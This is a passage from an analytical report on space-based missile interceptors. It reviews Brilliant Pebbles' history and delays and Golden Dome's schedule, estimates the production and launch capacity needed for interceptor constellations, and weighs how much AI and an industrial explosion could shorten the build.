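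Even in 1989, officials disagreed about the date. The Los Angeles Times' *‘Brilliant Pebbles’ a Last Hope?* reports that Defense Secretary Richard Cheney told Congress that if Brilliant Pebbles failed, the first deployment would be delayed two years, past the turn of the century. That implies the first deployment was planned for the late 1990s, several years later than Abrahamson's date.

### Three flight tests

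The first flight test took place on August 25, 1990. A small rocket carried a pebble's sensors, processor and steering system into space, where they were to track the rocket's burning third stage. An explosive bolt fired too early, and the protective fairing bent and tore out the equipment that sent data to the ground. The SDIO lost contact after 81 seconds.

In the second test, in April 1991, the interceptor failed to pick up its target. The SDIO called one of these early flights 90 percent successful. According to the Department of Defense Inspector General, GAO later found that the SDIO had lowered the goals without disclosing the change, and that the claim was significantly overstated by the original goals.

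The third test, on October 22, 1992, was the most ambitious. The 30-kilogram vehicle was supposed to accelerate to 2 kilometers per second, half the speed assumed for most of the constellations in the previous section, and pass within 10 meters of a target. Pieces fell off the booster 17 seconds after liftoff, and safety officers destroyed it at 55 seconds. The program ended before anyone tried to hit a target with a pebble.

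With so little flight data, the SDIO relied on computer simulations to estimate how well the constellation would work. GAO's *Strategic Defense Initiative* (1992) accepted that no other method was available so early. But the simulations assumed that each interceptor would detect, track, hit and destroy its target as specified, and nobody had built and tested a complete interceptor. The SDIO had also suspended formal reviews of the simulations in 1991, partly because it lacked money and partly because the design was changing too quickly to check.

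### A new mission and the end

The Soviet threat that had justified thousands of pebbles was disappearing by then. In January 1991, President George H. W. Bush redirected the program toward limited attacks from any source, including accidental launches. The planned constellation shrank from about 4,000 interceptors to about 1,000 because the job had become easier, so the reduction isn't evidence of better technology. GAO's *Implications of SDIO's Changing Ballistic Missile Defense Architecture* (1991) reported that changing missions and an unstable design had forced costly redesigns.

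Iraq's missile attacks during the Gulf War briefly made missile defense more popular in Congress, but ground-based systems benefited most. The Missile Defense Act of November 1991 called for a defense that complied with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which banned interceptors in space. The act funded research on Brilliant Pebbles but excluded it from the first deployment.

Cooper kept spending heavily on Brilliant Pebbles anyway. At a hearing in April 1992, Senator Sam Nunn, who chaired the Armed Services Committee, accused him of undermining the ground-based system that Congress had asked for. Cooper responded by cutting $2 billion from the planned budget for space-based interceptors, which delayed Brilliant Pebbles by 30 months. That summer, Nunn argued that nobody would need it before 2005. The Clinton administration reduced the program to basic technology work in early 1993, and Congress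 then cut a $640 million request for 1994 to $35 million. The Pentagon stopped work on it on December 1, 1993, after spending nearly $1.1 billion. The Strategic Defense Initiative as a whole had cost more than $30 billion, according to GAO (1993).

### Sorting the causes of delay

Most of the delay that can be traced to a cause came from money and politics. Congress cut the Strategic Defense Initiative's 1990 budget 20 percent below the minimum the SDIO said it needed, and the SDIO blamed the cut for the two-year delay in the decision on full-scale development. The schedule slipped 30 months in 1992 as a direct result of the dispute with Nunn. The end of the Cold War contributed to both disputes by making it harder to argue that the system was urgent.

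The technical delays were shorter. The failed bolt in 1990 caused a 10-month delay, according to GAO's *Strategic Defense Initiative* (1991). In 1993 the contractors' first flight tests slipped another six months because the Air Force had grounded one company's rockets and the Army was late preparing equipment for the other's test. None of these delays came from a fault in the pebble itself. The Department of Defense Inspector General found the contractors largely on schedule until the restructuring of January 1993.

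The 18-month extension of December 1991 is harder to classify because it followed the change of mission but may also have corrected a plan that was too hurried. In March 1991 GAO had criticized the program for concurrency, which means starting one stage of development before the previous one is finished. The SDIO planned to pay contractors to improve the design before Livermore had shown that the concept worked. The test schedule had no slack left, and another four-month delay would have pushed it past the president's deployment decision in the summer of 1993. The Congressional Budget Office's *Concurrent Weapons Development and Production* (1988) notes that critics blamed the same practice for problems with the B-1B bomber and the failure of an Army anti-aircraft gun. The SDIO later reduced the overlap significantly. If that took some of the 18 months, the program accepted a delay to lower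 the risk of building the wrong thing.

Cooper wrote in January 1993 that funding, not technology, set the pace, and that enough money might cut the schedule by up to half. He had an interest in saying so, but he also had some evidence. In January 1992 he and his staff conceived Clementine, a space probe that would carry Brilliant Pebbles cameras and sensors, and it launched two years later. It took almost 1.8 million images of the Moon before a computer malfunction used up its fuel and ended its trip to an asteroid. Clementine showed that much of the hardware worked in space, though it did not have to intercept a missile.

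Brilliant Pebbles also ended before its hardest tests. The contractors had planned their own flight tests and the integrated system tests for 1994 and 1995, when serious technical problems would have been most likely to appear. The short list of technical delays is therefore a minimum for what the program would have faced had it continued.

A related program gives some idea of what might have followed. The Los Angeles Times (2001) reported that the Pentagon had been trying since the mid-1980s to develop satellites that could track warheads in midcourse, and that many of the components were still immature. Congress had shortened the schedule to get a missile shield sooner. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2001) warned that the satellites might miss their first deployment date. The Pentagon later scaled back the program, and two demonstration satellites reached orbit in 2009.

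### Golden Dome's dates

Golden Dome began with an even shorter promise than Abrahamson's.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| January 2025 | President Trump orders a missile defense that includes interceptors in orbit |
| May 2025 | Trump promises to complete it in about three years, so by mid-2028 |
| April 2026 | General Guetlein tells Congress that he will not produce boost-phase interceptors unless they are affordable and scalable |
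| June 2026 | The program holds one of its first two large tests, at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico |
| October 2026 | Twelve companies hold interceptor contracts worth $3.2 billion, but their hardware has passed only ground tests |
| November 2026 | The Pentagon gives summer 2028 as its goal for initial capability and 2035 for completion |
| 2027 and 2028 | First interceptor tests in orbit planned |

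In the 18 months after Trump's promise, the completion date slipped by about seven years. 2028 is still a goal for "initial operational capability", according to DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026). The Pentagon has not published the system's design, so the public cannot tell how many interceptors, if any, would have to be in orbit by 2028.

The large tests of 2026 provide little evidence about interceptors either. DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026) reported that, according to Lieutenant General Brian Gibson, Golden Dome's vice director, the tests checked software and new links between sensors and weapons. If interceptors first fly in 2027 and 2028, factories would have to start producing them before the test results were in to have a constellation of thousands ready by summer 2028. GAO objected to a less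 extreme overlap between testing and production in 1991.

Funding is again a threat. Congress gave the program nearly $25 billion in a one-off budget law in 2025, and the program had committed all of it by November 2026. For 2027, the Pentagon requested only $398 million through the regular budget and $17.1 billion through another one-off law. Senate appropriators said this approach threatened the program's success and proposed adding $9.4 billion to the regular budget instead. They also asked for an independent cost estimate because Guetlein's figure of $185 billion is far below the CBO's $1.2 trillion. Guetlein warned in August that the dispute put the program at risk.

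The United States removed one obstacle to earlier programs when it left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, but a condition on cost has returned in a new form. The Reagan administration had agreed to deploy a defense only if it could survive an attack and if adding to it cost less than the countermeasures against it. Guetlein's condition is looser, since he has not said what price counts as affordable, but it could also keep the interceptors out of production, even if they pass every flight test.

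### A more recent benchmark

The Space Development Agency (SDA), which the Pentagon set up in 2019 to buy small military satellites quickly, runs a comparable program that uses modern factories and rockets. It orders communications and missile-tracking satellites in batches called tranches. Tranche 0 was a trial batch of 28. The first of these satellites were due in orbit in September 2022 and launched in April 2023, seven months late. SDA's *On Orbit* gave late 2024 as the planned start of Tranche 1 launches, but they began in September 2025.

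Both tranches took roughly 30 percent longer than planned to reach their first launch, counting from the first contracts, which the agency signed in August 2020 and February 2022. This is a good record by military standards. If Golden Dome slipped by the same proportion, Trump's three years would become almost four, ending in the first half of 2029. If the same slippage applied to the time remaining from November 2026, completion would move from 2035 to 2037 or 2038.

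Those dates are probably optimistic for Golden Dome. The SDA's satellites carry sensors and radios, which companies already knew how to build, and the delays are measured only to the first launch of each batch. An interceptor satellite also has to hit an accelerating missile within a few minutes. A forecaster who gives Brilliant Pebbles any weight must also allow for the possibility that no constellation is ever deployed.

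### Programs that were fast

Other programs show that long delays aren't inevitable. The US Navy began developing Polaris, its first submarine-launched ballistic missile, at the end of 1956, and the first armed submarine went on patrol in November 1960. Both the missile and the submarine were new. To save time, the Navy accepted a shorter range for the first version of the missile, and it built the first submarine by cutting an unfinished attack submarine in two and adding a missile section. The Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957 also made the program urgent, so money was seldom the main constraint.

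Starlink is the better comparison for the number of satellites. SpaceX announced the project in January 2015, flew two test satellites in 2018 and launched its first batch of 60 in May 2019. Seven years later it had more than 10,000 satellites in orbit. SpaceX owned the rockets and the factory and could keep changing the design as it learned. It could also start selling internet service with an incomplete constellation and replace satellites that failed.

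Polaris and Starlink both had a stable purpose and managers with the authority to trade performance for speed. An interceptor program could copy much of this. But an early Polaris with a shorter range could still deter, and an early Starlink with gaps in coverage could still earn money. A defense meant to disarm a rival fails at its main purpose if it has gaps, because the rival can launch through them. An interceptor program would also have to stop missiles that the rival is redesigning to get through, a problem neither earlier program faced.

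### What carries over to an AI-assisted program

Past delays are a poor guide to how quickly AI could do engineering work. Brilliant Pebbles was designed at the pace of human engineers, and no earlier program had AI that could write and check most of its software. If AI sped up these tasks enough, the ratios of actual to promised time from past programs would be misleading. The delays of the early 1990s also don't prove that a space-based interceptor was technically impossible then, because Congress and the Clinton administration ended Brilliant Pebbles before anyone could find out.

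The history is more useful for identifying which delays AI would have to remove. Faster design work would not have restored the 1990 budget or won over Nunn. It might have shortened the redesigns after the change of mission, and better checking might have caught the faulty bolt. The SDIO could also have improved its simulations much faster, but it would still have needed flight data to confirm them. AI that speeds up only design would get a program to its flight tests sooner, but neither Brilliant Pebbles nor Golden Dome's interceptors had passed theirs.

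Cheaper interceptors could also weaken the political causes of delay. Abrahamson predicted in 1989 that once companies were competing to build pebbles, each addition to the constellation would cost less than the last. If AI made that true, Congress would have less to fight over, and Guetlein's condition would be easier to meet. A government that believed its lead in AI was temporary might also speed up the project, as the United States did with Polaris after Sputnik. The schedule would then depend mainly on testing and on how fast satellites could be built and launched.

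## Estimating how fast interceptors could be built, launched and replaced

Once an interceptor satellite has passed its flight tests, the time needed to fill a constellation depends on factories and rockets. The estimates below use the industry of late 2026 and its published expansion plans, without automated factories or any other help from AI. The procedure has four steps:

1. Turn the constellation into a number of satellites, a total mass and a number of launches.
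2. For each stage of the work (making interceptors, making satellite buses and launching), find how many satellites a year it could support. The lowest of these numbers is the real output, P.
3. Multiply P by the satellites' life in years, L. If the result is smaller than the constellation, the defender can never finish it.
4. Otherwise, divide the constellation by P and add the time that factories need to reach full speed.

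### Why slow production never catches up

Any satellite still working in orbit must have gone up within the last L years. In that time the defender can launch at most P × L satellites, so

largest possible constellation = P × L

If each satellite lasts five years, a constellation of 7,800 needs 7,800 ÷ 5 = 1,560 replacements a year. This matches the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) figure of nearly 1,600 that TWZ quotes. A defender who launched only 1,000 satellites a year would never have more than 5,000 in orbit.

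The formula assumes that every satellite lasts exactly five years. If a fifth of the constellation fails each year instead, losses begin at once and the defender approaches the ceiling more slowly:

years to finish = −L × ln(1 − N ÷ (P × L))

At 2,000 satellites a year, building a constellation of N = 7,800 takes 3.9 years if each satellite lasts exactly five years, but 7.6 years if satellites fail at random with an average life of five years. Starlink's record is closer to the first case. SpaceX has launched more than 12,400 Starlink satellites since 2019, and nearly 11,000 still work, according to *SpaceX is on track for record-setting Starlink deployments* (2026). The examples below therefore assume a fixed life.

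Making interceptors last longer would help as much as building a bigger factory. Higher orbits have less air drag, but they put interceptors farther from their targets. Refueling in orbit could also extend interceptors' lives, but Stein and colleagues doubt that it suits a large constellation, because it would take thousands of risky rendezvous and other parts would still wear out.

### Satellites and rockets available now

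SpaceX's factory in Redmond, Washington, is the best guide to how fast anyone can make satellites. It made about 70 Starlinks a week between December 2025 and April 2026, a rate of 3,640 a year, according to GeekWire's *SpaceX is churning out 70 Starlink satellites a week in Redmond*. Amazon's rival factory went from one satellite a month to "tens" a week in little more than a year, so a company with enough money can expand satellite production quickly.

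SpaceX launched 3,180 Starlinks in 2025 and another 1,589 in the first half of 2026. Nearly all its launches use Falcon rockets, mainly the partly reusable Falcon 9. *SpaceX launches its 50th mission of the year, sends 25 Starlink satellites* (Wall, 2026) reported that the company made a record 165 orbital launches in 2025 and was on course in April for about 160 in 2026. It reached its hundredth Falcon launch of 2026 in August, according to Starlust's *SpaceX hits 100th Falcon launch of the year* (2026). A typical Starlink flight carries 25 to 29 satellites, so roughly 120 of the 165 launches in 2025 served Starlink.

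The United States put 2,712 tons of payloads into orbit in 2025, out of a world total of 3,194 tons. These figures come from Jonathan's Space Pages' *Satellite statistics*, a catalog by the astronomer Jonathan McDowell.

Starship, SpaceX's much larger rocket, could raise these limits. SpaceX designed it to carry 100 tons and to be rapidly reusable (*The SpaceX IPO filing is filled with AI bets, Starship dreams*, 2026). It first reached orbit on September 28, 2026, and released its first working satellites there (Wall, *Wow! Watch SpaceX's Starship megarocket deploy satellites into orbit for 1st time*, 2026). On the next flight, in November, SpaceX caught the returning upper stage for the first time (Jewett, *SpaceX Catches Starship In Landing After Orbital Flight for First Time*, 2026). The booster had a fault and came down in the Gulf of Mexico instead of returning to its tower (EconoTimes,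 *Starship Reaches Orbit as Super Heavy Splashes Down in the Gulf*, 2026).

That flight carried 26 Starlinks. SpaceX expects a full load to be 60 of its new V3 satellites, which are too big for Falcon. The Space Review reported that SpaceX told investors that reaching its planned launch rate "will require significant progress on several key milestones". Starship works, but nobody yet knows how often it will fly or how much it will routinely carry.

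### What launch costs

SpaceX charges $74 million for a Falcon 9 launch, or about $4,200 per kilogram for the 17.5 tons the rocket can carry when SpaceX recovers the booster. According to Stein and colleagues, SpaceX's own cost may be as low as $15 million, or $857 per kilogram, while the Air Force has paid about 50 percent more than commercial customers because of extra security and other requirements. The CBO's $500 per kilogram is a forecast for Starship and similar rockets.

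By the earlier mass equation, a satellite with a 4 km/s interceptor weighs about 0.7 tons, so a Falcon 9 could carry 24. Launching each would cost $3.1 million at the list price, $0.6 million at SpaceX's cost and less than $0.4 million at the CBO's price. Even the highest of these figures is small next to the CBO's estimate of $22 million for the satellite itself. The CBO's older estimates put launch at about 40 percent of the total cost, according to C4ISRNET, but its share is now below 5 percent.

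Launch costs would matter again if interceptors became very cheap. At the $1.3 million that Stein and colleagues use as the defender's best case, launching a satellite on a Falcon 9 at list price would cost more than twice as much as building it.

### Why an interceptor is harder to make than an internet satellite

Both kinds of satellite need power, radios, a computer and a way to hold their orbit, so a company that makes one could adapt its bus for the other. The kill vehicle is harder to make because it needs an infrared seeker that can pick out the missile's body beside its much brighter exhaust, and thrusters that push it sideways in the last seconds. The closest parts now in production are in the SM-3, a missile that US warships fire at ballistic missiles above the atmosphere. One version has a two-color infrared seeker and solid-fuel thrusters with adjustable power, according to Naval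 News' *U.S. Navy Seeks Over 600 Surface-to-Air Missiles in Budget Request*.

Each 4 km/s interceptor also needs about 415 kilograms of booster, according to Wright's equation, so 1,560 satellites a year would require about 650 tons of new rocket boosters. These motors must withstand up to five years of constant heating and cooling in orbit and then fire within seconds.

The interceptors are also dangerous to work with. Factory and launch crews would have to handle hundreds of kilograms of propellant per satellite, and one motor that ignited by accident could destroy a rocket and the 23 other interceptors aboard. Once the satellites are in orbit, the defender has to make sure that neither a software fault nor an intruder can fire them.

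The quality of interceptors is also harder to check than that of Starlink satellites. SpaceX learns about a bad Starlink design within days because customers use the satellites all the time. An interceptor can be used only once, so the defender has to use up some of each batch in tests to find out whether the batch works.

### How many interceptors factories make today

Raytheon builds two versions of the SM-3, the larger Block IIA at its maximum rate of two a month and the older Block IB at three or four a month, according to Defense Archives' *Previously terminated SM-3 IB interceptor restored to procurement*. Lockheed Martin makes far more of the PAC-3 MSE, which the Army's Patriot batteries fire at missiles inside the atmosphere. It delivered 620 in 2025 and has agreed to raise capacity to about 2,000 a year (Lockheed Martin, 2026). Small Wars Journal (2026) gives 2030 as the date for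 reaching that rate and $3.9 million as the price per missile. The SM-3 prices in the table are the Pentagon's 2027 budget request, as Naval News reports it, divided by the number of missiles.

| Interceptor | Output a year | Planned or possible output | Price each |
|---|---|---|---|
| SM-3 Block IIA | 24 | 36 planned, up to 144 possible | $31 million |
| SM-3 Block IB | 36–48 | 72–240 possible | $16 million |
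| PAC-3 MSE | 620 | About 2,000 by 2030 | $3.9 million |

Defense Archives calculated the "possible" figures from Raytheon's statement that output of many of its missiles will grow two to four times. Even at the top of both ranges, Raytheon would make 384 SM-3s a year, a quarter of the number of interceptors needed each year to maintain the CBO's constellation.

The PAC-3 is better evidence that a factory can make interceptors by the thousand, but it is easier to build because it doesn't have to survive for years in space and its targets are slower than an ICBM. Its lower price probably reflects both the easier job and the larger volume. Kill vehicles for space have been expensive partly because governments buy so few. Stein and colleagues estimate that the kill vehicle on the newer ground-based interceptors that defend the United States costs about $60 million in today's money, excluding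 the rocket, and note that larger orders could lower the price.

Orders have also been erratic. The Pentagon moved to cancel the Block IB in 2024 and restored it in 2026. Congress funded 12 Block IIAs for 2026, and the Pentagon then requested 136 for 2027. Suppliers have little reason to build bigger factories when orders are this unpredictable, so a firm order for thousands of interceptors could speed up production even without new technology.

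Expansion still takes years because all the suppliers have to expand together. Boeing (2026), which makes the PAC-3's seeker, needed its own seven-year agreement to triple output. Military Times' *Pentagon inks deals with Boeing, RTX to boost production of SM-3 components* (2026) reported that the Pentagon signed separate deals in August 2026 for the SM-3's avionics and ejector assemblies. Trouble with one part can delay everything else. *ICBM killer passes two key tests ahead of design review, Lockheed says* (Novelly, 2026) reported that rocket motor problems alone delayed the Next Generation Interceptor, a new ground-based missile, by 18 months.

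Buyers also wait years for interceptors they have ordered. THAAD interceptors bought in 2021, which the Army uses against shorter-range ballistic missiles, are due in April 2027, according to Breaking Defense's *No THAADs til 2027* (2025). Part of the wait for such missiles is time spent in a queue, and a government could move an urgent program ahead. But the factories are already busy replacing what the United States fired in the Iran war, including about half its stock of PAC-3 MSE interceptors.

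### Two constellations in tons and launches

The next table applies the first step of the procedure to the CBO's 7,800 satellites and to the 27,000 that would cover the Hami silo field with one shot at each missile. Both columns assume that each satellite weighs 0.7 tons and that a Falcon 9 carries 24 of them and a fully loaded Starship 140.

| | CBO constellation | Hami constellation |
|---|---|---|
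| Satellites in orbit | 7,800 | 27,000 |
| Total mass | 5,600 tons | 19,000 tons |
| Launches to fill it | 325 Falcon 9s or 56 Starships | 1,125 Falcon 9s or 193 Starships |
| Replacements each year | 1,560 | 5,400 |
| Replacement mass each year | 1,100 tons | 3,900 tons |
| Replacement launches each year | 65 Falcon 9s or 11 Starships | 225 Falcon 9s or 39 Starships |

At the CBO's $22 million per satellite, replacements would cost $34 billion a year for the smaller constellation and $119 billion for the larger one.

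### The CBO constellation in years

A factory as productive as SpaceX's could build the 7,800 satellite buses for the CBO's constellation in just over two years. Launching them would take 2.7 years if SpaceX gave up all of its yearly Starlink flights, about 120, although the Starlink network would then start to shrink.

Building the interceptors is the slowest step. Suppose the defender builds a new production line that matches Lockheed's plan for the PAC-3, with output rising steadily from zero to 2,000 a year over five years. The line would make 5,000 interceptors in that time. The remaining 2,800 would take another 1.4 years, plus about three months to replace the oldest satellites, which would be starting to fall by then. The constellation would be complete after 6.7 years, or in late 2035 if production began in 2029, after the orbital tests planned for 2027 and 2028.

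This answer depends heavily on the full production rate. If the line reaches 1,500 interceptors a year instead of 2,000, the constellation levels off at 7,500 interceptors, short of its planned size. If it reaches 4,000 a year in the same five years, the defender finishes in 4.4 years.

If the satellites are heavier than the table assumes, launch could become the slowest step instead. The CBO's launch price and its 5 percent share imply that its satellites weigh at most about 2.2 tons, three times the figure in the table. A Falcon 9 could carry only eight satellites that heavy. All 165 launches of 2025 would have carried 1,320, fewer than the 1,560 needed for upkeep, so the defender would depend on Starship. The CBO's near-polar orbits make this somewhat worse, because the Earth's rotation gives a rocket less help in reaching them.

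### The Hami constellation in years

Today's industry could not maintain 27,000 interceptors. The replacements would weigh more than everything the world launched in 2025. A factory with SpaceX's output could sustain 18,200 satellites, and the whole Falcon fleet could sustain 19,800. To maintain 27,000, the defender would need about one and a half times today's satellite production and a Starship that flies at least 39 times a year with full loads.

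Building interceptors is again by far the slowest step. The planned PAC-3 rate of 2,000 a year would support only 10,000 satellites. The table shows how long each constellation would take to build at different full production rates, assuming the factory always needs five years to reach full speed and launches keep pace with production.

| Interceptors a year at full speed | Years to reach 7,800 | Years to reach 27,000 |
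|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | Never | Never |
| 2,000 | 6.7 | Never |
| 4,000 | 4.4 | Never |
| 6,000 | 3.6 | 7.8 |
| 8,000 | 3.1 | 6.0 |
| 12,000 | 2.5 | 4.7 |

To cover Hami in six years, the defender would have to make four times as many interceptors a year as Lockheed plans to make PAC-3s. Nothing in physics rules this out, but no company has announced a factory that could make kill vehicles that work in space at anywhere near that rate.

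If somebody solved the interceptor problem, the speed of deployment would depend on Starship. Fifty full flights a year would carry 7,000 satellites and complete the constellation in 3.9 years, while a hundred would take about two years. Fifty half-full flights a year would never complete it. Stein and colleagues expect SpaceX to use Starship mostly for Starlink and for data centers in orbit, so a government might have to buy or commandeer the flights.

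### Building first and launching later

A defender could get around the ceiling for a while by keeping finished satellites on the ground. The CBO notes that surface-based interceptors can last 20 years or more and that crews can maintain and upgrade them. The factory that makes 1,500 satellites a year could have 7,800 stockpiled after 7.7 years, and 56 full Starship flights could launch them within months if the rocket flew often enough.

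The larger constellation would take much longer. At 2,000 interceptors a year, the defender would need 16 years to store 27,000. If they were launched rapidly, they would all come down at about the same time five years later, when the factory would have made only 10,000 replacements. The defender would also have no partial coverage while the stockpile grew, and little experience of running the constellation. But a defender planning to use the shield with a first strike might need full coverage only briefly, and could accept a constellation it could not sustain.

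## Judging how much AI could shorten the build

The build times so far assume that people do nearly all the work. AI could shorten them considerably, but it speeds up some steps far more than others, and the slow steps set a limit. If a program takes T years and AI makes a share p of the work s times faster,

new duration = T × (p ÷ s + 1 − p)

Suppose 60 percent of a six-year program speeds up tenfold and the rest doesn't speed up at all. The first part shrinks from 3.6 years to about four months, the rest still takes 2.4 years, and the whole program takes about 2.8 years. Speeding up the same 60 percent a thousandfold instead would save only about four more months.

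Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applies it to science and engineering, where experiments, large facilities and safety certification are hard for AI to speed up. Pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, expects a great deal from AI but writes that even infinitely capable AI would end up waiting for people to run experiments.

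### From design to integration

Design should speed up most. Pimpale expects AI to take over software first, then circuit boards and wiring. He is less sure about mechanical parts, because people seldom write down what they know about how physical objects behave, which has left models little to learn from. The shift to AI in software is already well advanced. By August 2026, researchers at the leading AI companies had largely stopped writing their own code, according to Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*.

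Flight tests are harder to shorten because the first ones have to supply the data that an AI simulation would learn from. Simulation is often proposed as a replacement for many of these tests, and there is some evidence for it. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025) cites an AI weather model that runs 45,000 times faster than traditional simulations. But that model learned from decades of recorded weather, and nobody has a comparable record of orbiting interceptors hitting accelerating missiles.

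A defender could also run tests in parallel. Showing with 95 percent confidence that an interceptor hits at least 90 percent of the time takes 29 hits in a row. That would take almost two and a half years at one test a month but about six months at five a month, and cheaper interceptors would make the faster pace affordable. Parallel tests help less while the design is still changing, since one flaw can spoil every test in a batch. The three Brilliant Pebbles flight tests were 8 and 18 months apart, and AI could probably have shortened the investigations and redesigns between them.

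*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that building a factory urgently takes six to nine months in China and two years or more in most Western countries. Converting an existing American car plant takes six to ten months. If the United States were in a hurry, it would therefore probably convert plants, though an interceptor factory also needs safe places to handle propellant.

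Once the factory opens, two numbers determine how long production takes. If output rises steadily to P satellites a year, a constellation of N satellites takes about

years to build = (years to reach full output ÷ 2) + (N ÷ P)

as long as the answer is shorter than a satellite's life. Reaching full output two years sooner therefore saves only one year. For 7,800 satellites, raising full output from 2,000 a year to 4,000 saves about two. AI has to make the factory bigger or more productive, as well as quicker to start.

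Some of the physical work can only go so fast. Solid rocket propellant has to harden after casting, and inspectors then have to check it for cracks. Launches depend on pads, weather and how soon a returning rocket can fly again. AI could improve launch schedules and find faults faster, but launching the CBO's 7,800 satellites would still take 56 full Starship flights. Integration, the work of connecting the satellites to sensors and commanders, is mostly software, so it should speed up almost as much as design, apart from final checks on the working constellation.

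The next table gives rough numbers for these stages for the CBO's constellation. The first column extends the earlier schedule, in which output takes five years to reach 2,000 satellites a year. In the second, AI does the office work and output reaches the same level in three years. In the third, capable robots also help build and run the factory, and output reaches 4,000 satellites a year in two years. The AI columns are meant as illustrations and are not forecasts.

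| Stage | Without AI | AI does the office work | Robots do the physical work too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 2 years | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Flight tests | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Production and launch | 6.7 | 5.4 | 3 |
| Final integration | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Total | 11.2 | 7.4 | 4.5 |

Automating office work with AI makes the whole program only 1.5 times faster, and adding robots makes it 2.5 times faster, even though design is ten times faster in both cases. Most of the remaining time goes to production, so the strongest argument for a very short build has to be about factories. Generous and colleagues, who work at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory and expect AI to disrupt the pace of science, note that even modest changes to American warheads typically take a decade.

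### Where a tenfold saving could come from

Pimpale cites the financial accounts of two American launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, to support his forecast of a tenfold fall in cost. Research and development makes up 28 to 48 percent of their spending. Another 21 to 22 percent goes to finance, legal work, contracts and other administration. The remaining 31 to 51 percent is the direct cost of what they sell, which includes materials and technicians but also engineers who check quality and plan production.

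If AI made all the research, development and administration free, these companies' costs would fall by a factor of only two to three. For costs to fall by a factor of ten, the direct cost would also have to fall by about 70 to 80 percent. Pimpale thinks it can, because the price of parts includes their makers' engineering. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to find its orientation, can cost over $100,000, although its camera, housing and processor may cost only a few thousand dollars. Most of the rest pays for design and testing. He expects larger savings on military hardware, which needs more paperwork and staff with security clearances.

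Star trackers have high design costs per unit because manufacturers sell so few, and an order for thousands of satellites would spread those costs out even without AI. This weakens the argument, because a forecaster can't credit the same saving to both mass production and automation. Rocket Lab and Firefly are also developing new rockets, so research is a larger share of their spending than it would be at a factory producing a finished design.

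If satellites cost a tenth as much, replacing those in the CBO's constellation would cost about $3.4 billion a year instead of $34 billion. That would ease the kind of budget dispute that held up Brilliant Pebbles, but it would shorten the build only if a lack of money was causing the delay.

Timing is another limit. Pimpale sets his scenario between 2032 and 2038 and thinks a state would need two to five years to break out after gaining a large enough lead in AI. His plan includes about 100,000 interceptors in orbit. If a factory took two years to reach full output, it would then have to make 25,000 a year to finish them within five years. That is more than twelve times the rate Lockheed plans for its PAC-3, and it is hard to imagine without much more automation of physical work than he assumes.

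### The case for an industrial explosion

An industrial explosion would supply that automation. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought argue that it could happen in three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers and gets more out of existing factories. In the second, robots replace the workers, and factories can copy themselves about once a year with current technology. In the third, very small machines might copy themselves within days or weeks.

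The argument depends on robots removing the shortage of workers. A company that builds a second factory today must find people to run it, which limits how much it is worth building. If robots can do the work, factories can build their own workers and reinvest most of what they produce. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that a capable humanoid robot costing $100,000 would earn back its price in less than six months. Investors would then fund robots as fast as factories could make them.

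Binder tests the idea with the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. He replaces workers with robots and computer chips and calculates the fastest rate at which all these industries could expand together. With 2017 production methods, physical output could double roughly every year. Even with construction delays, the doubling time stays well under two years, and an economy that reinvested only half its output would double every 20 months. His more technical account, *The AI industrial explosion, part 1*, finds that costlier mining would slow growth only slightly, but replacing fossil fuels would slow it more.

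The first doubling would take longer. The United States makes many consumer goods but too few machine tools and almost no capable robots, so it would first have to build up the industries that equip all the others. Binder expects overall output to take several years to double. Electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again. These periods start only when AI can do the cognitive work that people do, including controlling robots.

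But to build a constellation, the defender needs only one industry to grow rapidly, not the whole economy to double. The 27,000 satellites for Hami would weigh 19,000 tons, about as much as 13,000 cars. The next table shows what rapid growth could achieve, starting with a factory that already makes 2,000 interceptors a year and assuming that launches keep up. The last column uses the 640,000 interceptors that Aschenbrenner's claim implies for China's new silos.

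| Output doubles every | Years to 7,800 | Years to 27,000 | Years to 640,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.3 | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| 1 year | 1.9 | 3.4 | 7.8 |
| 2 years | 2.5 | 5.0 | 14 |

If industrial capacity doubled every year, a constellation that today's industry could never sustain would take less than three and a half years to build. This result best supports the claim that AI could make a defense of this size possible. Aschenbrenner's version would be much harder to build because its 640,000 satellites would weigh about 450,000 tons, 140 times the mass the world launched in 2025. Rocket production, launch pads and propellant plants would have to grow just as quickly.

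Production of a single product has doubled yearly before. Denain and Rivière calculate that American production of fighter planes grew 2.8-fold a year during the Second World War, and that American and European production of artillery shells for Ukraine grew 1.7-fold a year. At those rates, a factory making 200 interceptors a year would reach 8,000 a year in about three and a half years and seven years, respectively. But the wartime factories included car plants with experienced workers, and no such industry exists for kill vehicles. The United States took four years to build up synthetic rubber production from almost nothing.

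### Weak links

Many economists doubt that growth would accelerate this much, because production depends on many tasks that can't replace one another. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call the scarcest of these tasks weak links. In their model, the weakest link limits total output even if the output of every other task is unlimited. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, annual growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075. If the whole economy instead behaves like the computer industry, growth explodes, but not until around 2060.

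These dates are sensitive to the model's assumptions. Jones and Tonetti label the work preliminary, and less than three weeks before their March 29 draft, Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, quoted them as saying that an explosion might become detectable only after 2100. Their model extrapolates from past automation, while Binder starts from AI that can already do all cognitive work, so much of the disagreement is about whether and when such AI will exist.

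Binder also replies that if people must still do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 can move to it, and output can grow 20-fold before labor runs short. This works for tasks that more people can speed up, such as assembly or inspection, but less well for an interceptor program, where the remaining task may be to wait for a test flight or for a rocket to return.

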